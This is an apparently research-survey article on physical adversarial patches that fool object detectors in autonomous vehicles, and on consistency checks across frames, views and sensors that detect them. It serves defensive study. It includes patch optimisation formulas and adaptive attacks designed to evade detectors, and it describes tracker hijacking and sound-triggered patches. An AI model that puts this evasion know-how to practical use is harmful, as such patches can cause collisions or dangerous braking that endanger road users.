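# Detecting physical adversarial patches by consistency across video frames, camera views and sensors

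## What is a physical adversarial patch, and what is a consistency check?

A physical adversarial patch is a real-world pattern that causes a computer vision model to make errors when a camera captures the pattern. An attacker may print it on a sticker or poster, show it on a screen or project it onto a surface. People may take it for graffiti or an advertisement, while the model misses a real object, misclassifies one or reports an object that is not there. Autonomous cars, drones and robots depend on such models, and a wrong output can lead to a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop.

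A consistency check compares two estimates of the same fact about a scene and raises an alarm when they disagree by more than a set amount. For example, an object labelled "person" is suspect if it keeps pace with motorway traffic. The check does not depend on what the patch looks like, unlike many defences, which search the image for traces of the patch such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

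### How an attacker makes a patch

The earliest adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters to make a neural network give a wrong output, were digital images in which every pixel was changed by an amount too small to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced a small part of the image without trying to hide the change. A classifier, a model that assigns one class to a whole image, labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the same classifier output "toaster" with 99% confidence.

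The attacker finds such a pattern by solving an optimisation problem:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ l\sim L,\ t\sim T}\big[\,J\big(f(A(p,x,l,t))\big)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph, $l$ a place in the photograph and $t$ a set of viewing conditions such as distance, angle and lighting. The operator $A$ transforms the patch according to $t$ and pastes it into $x$ at $l$, and the model $f$ processes the result. The loss $J$ is a number that falls as the output of $f$ gets closer to what the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the photographs, places and conditions. In practice a program draws a random batch of photographs, places and conditions, computes how each pixel of the patch should change to lower the average loss, changes the pixels slightly and repeats with a new batch.

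Averaging over viewing conditions is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) because earlier adversarial examples often stopped working after a small change of viewpoint. They averaged over camera distance, rotation, lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer, and printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a classifier output "rifle". Of 100 photographs from many viewpoints, 82% were classified as "rifle" and 2% as "turtle". For a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso", the success rate was 59%. Covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the surface.

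Object detectors, which locate and label many objects in one image, looked like harder targets. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested an existing adversarial stop sign on two common detectors and found that both still recognised it. The paper argued that a pattern would have to survive changes of scale, view angle and illumination, as well as shifts of the detector's own box. Less than a year later, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues optimised a poster to lower the highest "stop sign" probability in any box the detector proposes, until it fell below the level at which the detector reports an object. The poster hid a stop sign from the detector YOLO v2 in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. On Faster R-CNN, for which they had not optimised the poster, the outdoor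 figure was 40.2%. These figures are shares of frames, so they don't show how long a patch keeps its effect as the camera approaches.

A patch has a limit on its area and none on its strength. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, express this with a mask $m$ that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

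The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Its area is limited because the attacker controls only a surface in the camera's view, such as a sign or the back of a car. The strength of the change needs no limit because, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, many systems run without a person looking at every input. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) adds that Brown and colleagues dropped the limit because small perturbations could not get past existing defences. The material still sets some limits, since a printer reproduces only certain colours and a screen has a maximum brightness. But a defence that assumes a small change in every pixel guarantees nothing against a large change in a few. Attackers now optimise the size of the patch too. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial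 Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a median patch area of 8.3% for a method that adapts the size to each image.

### Three goals of an attack

Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks on vehicle sensors by the attacker's goal. Three of these goals apply to patches. A hiding attack makes the model miss a real object. For example, if an adversarial poster hid a stop sign from the detector, a car that relied on the detector alone would drive into the junction. A creating attack makes the model report an object that is not there. For example, stickers on a wall could make it report a stop sign, causing the car to halt in moving traffic. A misclassification attack makes the model give a real object the wrong class, such as labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

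*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) studies a misclassification attack on a moving vehicle. The attacker displays a patch on an LCD monitor mounted on the back of a car, or projects one, so that the detector in the car behind labels the vehicle ahead "person". On a highway, the following car may then brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist. The largest patch in the simulated tests measured 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, about 2% of the picture, but in most scenes it was big enough to cover a car completely from behind.

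The attack's goal also determines the evidence a consistency check can use. If a detector mislabels a car, it still draws a box around it, and the check can use the box's position, shape and history. The detector draws no box around a hidden object, so the evidence must come from earlier frames, another camera or another sensor.

### From camera frame to braking decision

A self-driving vehicle processes its sensor data in stages, and every consistency check compares outputs from some of these stages. The camera supplies frames, which are grids of pixel values. The object detector turns each frame into a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. According to Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 divides the frame into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes per cell, for a total of 1,805 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, a probability that it contains an object,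 and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector then discards low-scoring boxes and overlapping duplicates.

The tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object in successive frames into a track, which shows how the object moves and changes size in the image. Some vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points, or radar, which uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed. A speed sensor measures the speed of the ego vehicle, the one carrying this equipment. The planner uses the classes, tracks and measurements to choose a path and a speed, which the control system carries out.

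| Stage | Output | For a car labelled "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Frame of pixel values | The back of a car with a lit monitor on it |
| Object detector | Box, class and confidence for each object | A box around the car with the class "person" |
| Tracker | Track: one object's boxes over time | A wide box that hardly moves or changes size |
| Lidar and radar (optional) | 3D points, distance, relative speed | A car-sized shape with a relative speed near zero |
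| Planner | Path and speed | Hard braking |

The camera captures the patch on the monitor, and the detector passes the wrong class to the planner. The lidar and radar measurements and the ego vehicle's speed do not change.

### The general form of a consistency check

Let $A$ and $B$ be two estimates of one fact about the scene, and let $d(A,B)$ measure how far apart they are. The check raises an alarm when

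$$d(A,B)>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer sets in advance. If the fact is the distance to an object, $d$ is a difference in metres. If it is the object's class, $d$ can be 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement. PercepGuard, the check that Man and colleagues built, belongs to the latter kind. A small neural network infers a class $c'$ from the track alone, and the system raises an alarm if $c'$ differs from the detector's class $c$.

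The threshold $\tau$ is harder to choose for continuous quantities. Even without an attack, estimates never agree exactly, because sensors are noisy and boxes jitter from frame to frame. Setting $\tau$ high enough to avoid false alarms on ordinary roads also lets through any attack that keeps the disagreement below $\tau$.

The second estimate can come from another moment, another viewpoint or another sensor. *AD$^2$* (2026) presents a detector of attacks on end-to-end driving systems. The detector combines the first two sources, checking for irregularities between consecutive time steps and between cameras with overlapping fields of view.

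For the car with the monitor, a comparison over time uses the track of its bounding box. The box is wider than a pedestrian's and stays in the middle of the lane at nearly constant size, which fits a car and not a person. PercepGuard needs about five frames to infer this, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second.

A camera on a vehicle in the next lane could provide a second viewpoint. It captures the side of the car, where there is no monitor, and its detector outputs "car". Once the system matches both boxes to the same object, the two classes contradict each other. Two cameras close together on one windscreen would help less, since both have the monitor in full view.

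Radar offers a comparison with another sensor. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 100 km/h and its radar measures a relative speed near zero for the object ahead. The object must then also be moving at about 100 km/h, far too fast for someone on foot. In this example, lidar also measures the object to be as wide as a car.

These cross-checks work only if the estimates stay separate, because sensor fusion combines the data into a single estimate and can hide a disagreement. Even then, a cross-check will miss an attack that corrupts the estimates in the same way, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

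### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A check's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, the share of unattacked cases that raise one. Both rates are needed because a check that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. When the two rates are equal, an alarm gives no information about whether an attack is under way.

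Man and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 5% for PercepGuard on real driving videos. At that rate, a vehicle that tracks 1,000 objects in an hour would get about 50 false alarms, so what the system should do after an alarm is as important as the alarm itself.

The detection rate also has to be read alongside how often the attack works in the first place. Man and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector outputs the wrong class and no alarm follows:

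attack success = misclassification rate × (1 − detection rate)

Attackers who knew about PercepGuard caused misclassification in 87.6% of cases with their largest patch. The check detected 85.67% of those cases, so 12.55% of all attempts succeeded. It detected every case when the attackers did not know about it.

### Why the attacker must know about the check

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch against the model and the defence together. In the formula for the patch this means one more term:

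$$J_{\text{total}}=J_{\text{attack}}+\gamma\,S$$

Here $S$ is a score that rises with the likelihood of an alarm, and the weight $\gamma$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding one. For a consistency check, $S$ can be the disagreement $d(A,B)$, so the optimisation searches for a patch that produces the wrong output while keeping the two estimates in agreement.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed how much an attacker's knowledge of the detector matters. It tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and all ten failed against an attack designed for them. The paper distinguished attackers with no knowledge of the detector, limited knowledge (how the designers trained it, but not its parameters) and perfect knowledge. One method, a second neural network that sorts images into natural and adversarial, caught 98% of attacks on handwritten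 digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into one function and attacked that, they succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion to the images.

Later designers did run adaptive tests, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences and defeated them all, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault in those evaluations was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack strategy worked on all thirteen. One of the defences, Temporal Dependency, was a consistency check over time for speech rather than video.

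The broadest recent evidence on patches comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images, and concluded that adaptive attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". PAD, which segments the image to find the patch, held up relatively well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the complex model inside PAD, which makes it hard to compute the gradients that show how the patch should change. This is weak reassurance, because attackers have overcome such obstacles before. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences at a leading conference in 2018 owed their apparent strength to obstructed gradients, and attackers circumvented all seven. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a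 moving car.

Zmask and Jedi, two other defences in the same comparison, resisted for a more promising reason. Zmask looks for excessive activation inside the network, and Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, meaning unusually dense and irregular detail. A patch that suppresses these traits also loses much of its effect on the object detector. *SpaNN* (2025) measured a similar trade-off for its own patch detector by raising $\gamma$ in steps from 0 to 0.95. Where the adaptive patches began to escape detection, their effect on the object detector fell faster than the patch detection rate did.

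None of these are checks across time, viewpoints or sensors, but the same trade-off decides whether a consistency check is worth having. If a patch can keep the estimates in agreement only by no longer causing the wrong output, the check protects the vehicle even from an attacker who knows exactly how it works. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports a clear case where a check failed. It describes a physical attack on camera-based systems that follow a moving target, using patches designed to stay consistent over time. PercepGuard, using only the boxes from the last ten frames, detected 2.8% of these attacks, which is below its own false-alarm rate of about 5%. The comparison is rough because the false-alarm rate comes from driving data rather than the same videos, but a check with so low a detection rate gives no protection. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports a similar result in driving.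 A fixed camouflage pattern left the vehicle's label unchanged but shifted its estimated 3D box smoothly as the viewing angle changed, and the planner braked for no reason.

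## How steady is a patch's effect as a vehicle approaches it?

Checks that compare a model's outputs over time can detect a patch only if it works in some frames and fails in others. If a patch hides a pedestrian in one frame but not in the next, the pedestrian seems to vanish and return while the scene barely changes. Some defences, such as VisionGuard, treat this switching, known as flicker, as a sign of an attack.

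### Why a patch works in some frames and fails in others

A patch changes size in the image as the vehicle gets closer. For a simple pinhole camera,

$$s=\frac{fL}{D}$$

where $s$ is the size of an object in the image, $L$ its real size, $D$ its distance and $f$ the camera's focal length. Between 45 m and 4 m, a stop sign therefore grows about elevenfold. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, showed in simulation how much this matters. They made two versions of the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues, one for signs of 30 to 100 pixels and one for signs of 30 to 416 pixels. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLO v2 missed the sign.

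| Distance | Version for 30–100 pixels | Version for 30–416 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 6.7% | 98.6% |
| 5–10 m | 37.1% | 6.1% |
| 10–15 m | 68.3% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 81.1% | 1.0% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 58.5% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 99.1% |

A car approaching the second sign would miss it at 30 m, detect it for most of the way from 20 m to 5 m, and then miss it again.

The effect can also jump when the patch reaches certain sizes in the image. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a patch that works only while a sound signal blurs the camera image. In tests with the patch pasted into digital images at different sizes, its success against the detector YOLO v5 jumped at 32 and 64 pixels. The paper relates these jumps to the three scales at which YOLO v5 processes an image. As a vehicle approaches, a patch that grows past one of these sizes may start working between one frame and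 the next.

The viewing angle also changes, because a car drives past a roadside sign and its camera sees the sign more and more from the side. Vehicle movement blurs the image too, especially in poor light, when the camera needs a longer exposure. TPatch is an extreme example of blur's effect because it was designed to be sensitive to blur, and an ordinary patch should depend on it less. Under the strongest blur in one digital test, TPatch succeeded in 97% of cases when the blur ran at 45 degrees and in none when it ran at 105 degrees or more. In road tests, its success rate stayed near 100% in daylight, at dusk and against the light, because its optimisation had included changes in brightness.

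Detections can flicker even without a patch, because small changes in the image can move an object's confidence score above or below the detector's threshold. When Wang and colleagues filmed an ordinary stop sign on a real road, YOLO v2 detected it in every frame within 10 m, in 71.3% of frames at 10–15 m, in 31.3% at 15–20 m and in none beyond 20 m. A check that treats every disappearance as an attack would therefore raise false alarms on ordinary signs.

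The same instability inflates the reported success of patches. The sign with Eykholt and colleagues' patch went undetected in 71.2% of frames, averaged over nine distance bands from 4 m to 45 m, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary sign. The patch had a clear effect only within 10 m, and at 10–15 m YOLO v2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

### How long an attack has to last

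Missing an object in a few frames rarely matters to a vehicle with a tracker, because the tracker bridges short gaps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical tracker, which starts a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ successive frames and deletes it only after the object has gone undetected for $R$ successive frames. The paper cites a recommendation of $H=6$ and $R=60$ for video at 30 frames per second. With these settings, an attack that creates a false object has to last 0.2 seconds, while one that hides an object that already has a track has to last two seconds. Some systems use a much lower $R$. Wang and colleagues list $R=6$ for Baidu Apollo and $R=5$ for Autoware, two open-source driving systems.

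If a patch works in each frame with probability $p$, and the frames are independent of each other, the probability that it works in $n$ frames in a row is

$$P_n=p^n$$

At $p=0.9$ and $n=10$, this is 35%. But successive frames are far from independent. A car moving at 7 km/h travels only about 6.5 cm between two frames, so the camera captures almost the same view of the patch each time. Let $q$ be the probability that the patch works in a frame if it worked in the one before. Then

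$$P_n=p\,q^{\,n-1}$$

The table compares independent frames with a case in which the patch still works in 90% of all frames but $q$ is 99%, a value assumed for illustration.

| Frames in a row | Independent frames | Correlated frames ($q=0.99$) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 86% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 50% |

Two patches with the same success rate per frame can have very different effects on a tracker. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack that only hides objects needs a success rate above 98%, because a single detection in 60 frames is enough to keep the track. If frames were independent, even a patch with a success rate of 59 in 60 would hide an object for 60 frames in a row only 36% of the time.

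Correlation between frames also determines how much a patch's effect flickers. Over 60 frames, the patch with independent frames switches between working and failing about 11 times on average, while the patch with correlated frames switches about once. If a patch is unreliable, the tracker can bridge the gaps in detection, and the switching can reveal the attack. A more reliable patch avoids both problems. Flicker is therefore of limited value as evidence, since the patches that flicker most are often the ones the tracker already handles.

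### How long patches have lasted in tests

A per-frame success rate does not show how long each success lasts, and the usual scoring can exaggerate the danger. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that this scoring counts a pedestrian as missed if the detector's box overlaps the correct one too little. A car would still brake for a box around the pedestrian's upper body, so they measured the longest unbroken period in which the detector drew no box on the pedestrian at all.

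In one road test of a new patch, a person wore it on the chest, printed on A4 paper, and stood still facing a car that approached from 20 m at about 7 km/h. A phone inside the car filmed at 30 frames per second. The detector missed the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds. With three earlier patches under the same set-up, the runs lasted 12, 9 and 5 frames. When the person held a blank sheet instead, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9.

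The long gap began when the car was less than 4 m from the person and lasted until the car reached them. A tracker with $R=60$ would have kept the pedestrian's track for the first two seconds of the gap, while one with $R=6$ would have deleted the track after 0.2 seconds. The gap was long partly because the car was moving slowly. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 m in about 0.3 seconds, or nine frames, but it could not stop within that distance. It would have to react to detections from further away, where no comparable gap occurred in the test. Cao and colleagues give one duration for each patch, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also did not test whether a car would brake.

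TPatch's effect lasted longer still. Zhu and colleagues drove a small autonomous vehicle towards the patch at 5 km/h, from about 15 m to within 2 m, with a phone as the camera. They report the success rate over the 150 successive frames of each video in which the attack worked best. For hiding a stop sign, the rate was 100% on all three detectors they tested, so each detector missed the sign for at least five seconds without a break. Creating a false stop sign was harder, with an average success rate of 100% over the best 50 frames, 96% over the best 100 and 86.4% over the best 150. These figures are for patches optimised for the detector under attack. On other detectors, the success rate for creating a false sign fell to 64.2% over 150 frames.

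An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses needs a patch that works on many of them. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch, AdvAD, jointly on two detectors. They measured its effect by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws wrong boxes. On a standard set of still images, the average score of three detectors was 54.2 with a plain grey patch and 28.3 with AdvAD. One of the three, SSD, was not used in the optimisation, and its score fell from 56.9 to 32.1. The paper shows photographs of physical tests from several viewpoints and in several lighting conditions, but gives no success rates or durations. It is therefore unclear whether a patch that works on many detectors also keeps working as a vehicle approaches it.

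### Whether missed detections change how a car drives

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that hide stop signs make a car run the signs. They printed full-size signs with several published attacks and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 m to 4 m. In a driving simulator, they removed stop-sign detections at the rates they had measured for each distance. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard speed controller, and made ten runs at each test speed between 25 and 35 mph.

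None of the published attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign, although on average they hid the sign in about 45% of frames. They worked mainly at long range, when the car still had time to detect the sign as it got closer. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop. Under one attack on the detector YOLO v3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 m and 20 m, so the tracker was following the sign before the car had to brake.

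The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances at which a car must detect the sign in order to stop. Against YOLO v5, this raised the success rate at 20–25 m from 11.8% to 93.4%. At 35 mph, the car needed about 20 m to stop, and it ran the sign in all ten trials. At 25 mph, the car could brake later, and the same patch hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames at 10–15 m, so the car stopped every time. After a further change to the patch, the car ran the sign in 10% of trials at that speed. Averaged over the attacks and speeds tested, the redesigned patches caused violations in about 70% of trials.

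These results suggest that the attacker's task is easier than the two-second rule for trackers implies. The patch only has to hide the sign until the car is too close to stop. At 35 mph, the car takes about one second to go from 35 m to 20 m, or 29 frames at 30 frames per second. If the detector misses the sign throughout that stretch, the car may have no track of it when it should begin to brake. A check across frames would also have no earlier detection to compare with. The sign may suddenly appear at 15 m, which is a clear inconsistency, but the car can't stop within that distance.

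The finding that the original attacks caused no violations also depends on the car's settings. In a second test at 35 mph, with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the original attack on YOLO v5 made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With braking of 6 m/s², it caused no violations under either set of tracker settings. Pedestrian detection was more vulnerable than stop-sign detection. A published adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned one in 82%.

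All these simulations removed detections at random, so a miss in one frame did not make a miss in the next more likely. Successive views are similar, which suggests that real misses cluster. If they do, a patch with a moderate success rate could delete a track more often than in the simulations. Wang and colleagues did not test the full attack on a real self-driving car.

### Attacks that exploit the tracker

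A tracker that resists short gaps can still follow a false movement. At each frame it predicts where an object will be and then corrects the prediction with the detector's new box. For a position $x$ and velocity $v$ along one axis, the correction has the form

$$x_t=\hat{x}_t+K\,(z_t-\hat{x}_t),\qquad \hat{x}_t=x_{t-1}+v_{t-1}\,\Delta t$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the predicted position, $z_t$ the position of the new box, $\Delta t$ the time between frames and $K$ the weight of the new box. The tracker updates the velocity in a similar way.

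In tracker hijacking, the patch suppresses an object's real box and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches this box to the existing track and estimates that the object is moving sideways. Once the attack stops, the track may have drifted too far from the real object for the tracker to match them. The false track can then continue for up to $R$ frames, while the real object has no track until the detector has found it in $H$ frames. An attacker can use this to make a parked car seem to pull into the road, causing an emergency stop, or to make the car ahead seem to move out of the way, causing a collision.

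Jia and colleagues tested the hijacking attack digitally on 20 driving clips, hand-picked from a random sample of 100. The attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only erased the box succeeded in at most 25% of cases. A long memory protects a tracker against hiding attacks but makes hijacking worse. With $R=60$, a tenth of a second of false boxes can leave a false track for two seconds.

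In a later attack, *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) attached a printed patch to the back of a real car and hijacked its track in 77.5% of tests across different backgrounds, lighting conditions and directions of movement. In digital tests on four detectors and four trackers, the success rate was 98.1%, about four times that of Jia and colleagues' attack under the same conditions. In simulations with Apollo, the attack caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of cases on average. The attacker needed to know the detector in detail but not the tracker.

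Hijacking suggests that an attack doesn't have to last long to matter. It also leaves different evidence from a hiding attack. The false boxes may appear for only a few frames, but they suddenly change the track's velocity, and the real object then reappears beside the track with no history. A check that waits for disagreement over many frames could miss the first sign, while one that reacts to every sudden movement would have to tolerate ordinary errors in the detector's boxes.

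### Patches that change or wait for a trigger

A printed pattern has to work at every distance and angle from which the attacker wants to fool the camera. Hoory and colleagues (2020) and Chahe and colleagues (2023) have explored using a screen instead, which can show a different pattern for each range of viewing positions. Each pattern then has to work over a smaller range, which should reduce flicker in the patch's effect. Consistent with this, in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the version for a narrow range of sizes had the higher average success rate. But every switch abruptly changes the picture on the screen, which a comparison of successive frames might detect.

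TPatch changes its effect without changing its appearance. It is meant to hide or create an object only when the attacker aims a sound signal at the camera of a chosen car. It should stay harmless to other passing cars, so that a vehicle checking the road for patches finds nothing wrong. In road tests by Zhu and colleagues, the car's movement triggered the patch by accident in at most about 1% of frames. The blur caused by the sound could not explain the attack alone, since it hid a stop sign in only 3.3% of frames when there was no patch. Hiding attacks from the roadside worked reliably when the sound source was up to 6 m from the car.

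The trigger lets an attacker limit the patch's effect to the moments when it matters, so the absence of an effect in earlier frames does not prove that a patch is harmless. The trigger also suddenly blurs the image just as an object appears or disappears. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing each image's quality with that of the previous one and giving less weight to detections from degraded frames. That could expose the trigger, but ordinary vibration and poor light also blur images, and a car that discounts every blurred frame would lose real detections.

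## Can comparing successive video frames expose a patch?

A car's surroundings change little in a fraction of a second, so a large change in the detector's output may point to an attack. But the camera and other vehicles move, so a check has to distinguish changes caused by this ordinary movement from changes that the scene does not explain. Three defences do this differently. AdvIT predicts the current frame from earlier ones, ADAV compares the detector's output with its output half a second earlier, and VisionGuard looks for erratic movement of the car itself.

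### AdvIT: predicting the current frame

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, used optical flow to allow for movement. Optical flow is a map of how far, and in which direction, each part of the picture has moved between two frames. The check has four steps:

1. A neural network estimates the flow between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. A program shifts the pixels of the earlier frame along this flow. The result is a pseudo-frame, a prediction of the current frame made only from earlier pixels.
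3. The detector processes the pseudo-frame and the current frame.
4. If the two outputs differ too much, the check raises an alarm.

In symbols, the pseudo-frame is

$$\hat{x}_t=\mathrm{warp}\big(x_{t-i},\ R(x_{t-i},x_t)+\alpha\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current frame, $x_{t-i}$ the frame $i$ steps earlier, $R$ the flow network and $\alpha$ a small random shift that makes the result harder for an attacker to predict. For an object detector, the agreement between the two outputs is

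$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{m}\ \mathrm{IoU}(\hat{b}_j,b_m)$$

Here $\hat{b}_1,\dots,\hat{b}_N$ are the boxes in the pseudo-frame and $b_m$ are the boxes in the current frame. IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose the pseudo-frame has four boxes, and each normally overlaps its counterpart with an IoU of 0.9. If a hiding attack conceals one of the objects in the current frame, $c$ falls from 0.9 to 0.675. With twenty objects, it falls only to 0.855. The score also ignores class labels, so a misclassification attack that turns "car" into "person" without moving the box leaves $c$ unchanged. A creating attack that adds a box to the current frame has no effect either, because $c$ averages over the boxes in the pseudo-frame.

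Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT on small perturbations spread over the whole image, not on patches. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame looks more inconsistent than a randomly chosen clean one. For object detection, the AUC was 97–100% with one earlier frame and 100% with five. The check takes between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds. Video at 30 frames per second has a new frame every 0.033 seconds, so only the fastest version can run in real time.

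### Whether a patch that moves with its object escapes the check

A later objection to AdvIT is that a printed patch stays on its object from frame to frame. If the patch was already in the earlier frame, the flow carries it into the pseudo-frame. The detector then makes the same mistake on both frames, so its outputs agree.

Some experiments by Xiao and colleagues seem to contradict this, because the AUC for object detection stayed at 97% or above even when they also attacked the earlier frames. But they computed a separate perturbation for each frame. Shifting and resampling the pixels can easily destroy such a perturbation, because it depends on their exact values. A patch, however, has to survive much larger distortions than a shift along the flow.

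Stronger attacks were also harder to detect. When Xiao and colleagues raised the limit on the change to each pixel from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255, the AUC fell from 98.3% to 83.5% with one earlier frame and from 99.9% to about 95% with five. Patch attacks have no such limit on how much each pixel can change.

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) provides further support. It describes Themis, a defence designed to find patches and cover them. To save computation, Themis searches only some of the frames in full. In the frames between, it predicts the patch's position by moving the suspicious region along the optical flow. Errors in these predictions lowered the detector's mean average precision by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the flow follows a patch well. Neither set of experiments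 tested whether a patch still fools the detector after the shift, but the way attackers make patches gives good reason to expect that it does.

AdvIT's adaptive test does not settle the matter. Xiao and colleagues did run an adaptive attack, which optimised a perturbation $e$ of the current frame to fool the detector on the current frame and on the pseudo-frames together:

$$J\big(f(x_t+e)\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}J\big(f(\mathrm{warp}(x_{t-i},\ R(x_{t-i},x_t+e)+\alpha))\big)$$

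The detection rate stayed almost the same. But the earlier frames $x_{t-i}$ in this formula are clean, so the attacker can influence a pseudo-frame only by causing errors in the flow network's estimate of where pixels have moved. A physical patch changes the earlier frames directly, which makes the attacker's task much easier.

An attacker can also mislead the flow network. AdvIT used FlowNet, an encoder-decoder network, and *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) found that patches considerably disturb such networks. Networks that process the image at several scales were disturbed less, as were classical methods that don't use neural networks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) adds that such a patch can cause large errors far from its position in the image, and that minor changes to the network's architecture prevent the attack.

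An attacker gains little by just disrupting the optical flow, because a garbled pseudo-frame disagrees with the current frame and triggers the alarm. The false flow would have to produce a pseudo-frame on which the detector makes the desired mistake. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, 2022) took a step in this direction by adding a consistency term to flow attacks, which made them less noticeable to detection methods. None of these works tested a flow attack against AdvIT with a physical patch, so this approach remains hypothetical. It would be simpler for the attacker to leave the patch in view for a few frames.

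### Requiring several suspicious frames in a row

A related method compares each frame with an altered copy of itself and uses successive frames only to confirm the result. Chai, Lu and Velipasalar (2021), in *Weighted Average Precision*, reduced the number of colour levels in each frame and ran the detector YOLO v3 on both versions. They measured the distance between the two outputs, giving less weight to small boxes because these differ more easily by chance. The method raises an alarm only if the distance exceeds a threshold in $R$ successive frames. They set $R=3$ because Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking attack had succeeded within three frames.

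The rule removes many isolated false alarms, but a single unflagged frame cancels the alarm. If the method flags each attacked frame with a probability of 90%, and the frames are independent, it flags three in a row only 73% of the time. Without the time rule, the distance detected attacks more accurately than two standard measures in 38 of 40 comparisons. All the attacks were digital perturbations. A physical patch may well still work after the colour levels are reduced, because its maker already allows for printing errors and changes of light. The two outputs would then agree, and the method could miss the patch.

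A lasting attack helps a rule of this kind but defeats a majority vote over a few frames. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches on three driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. The errors persisted for about six to eight frames, and the paper concludes that a defence requiring agreement over three to five frames would fail. It inferred this from how long the errors lasted and did not test such a defence.

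### ADAV: comparing detections half a second apart

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defense against patches that suppress most or all of the detections in an image. ADAV compares the raw output of the detector YOLOv5s, a set of 25,200 candidate boxes, with the output for the frame 0.5 seconds earlier, so it needs no optical flow. If the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV treats this as a sign that a patch has entered the view.

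A second stage then looks for the patch. It uses gradient-based attribution to compute how strongly each pixel contributed to the difference between the two outputs. It adds up these contributions in windows of 20 by 20 pixels and covers every window whose total is far above the typical value for that image. The detector processes the covered image again, and the new output goes into a queue that supplies the reference for later frames.

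The difference between two clean frames half a second apart averaged 25.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2. When the later frame contained a patch, the average was 46.9 and the standard deviation 4.7. If both sets of differences were normally distributed, a threshold near 38 would misclassify about 2.5% of each group.

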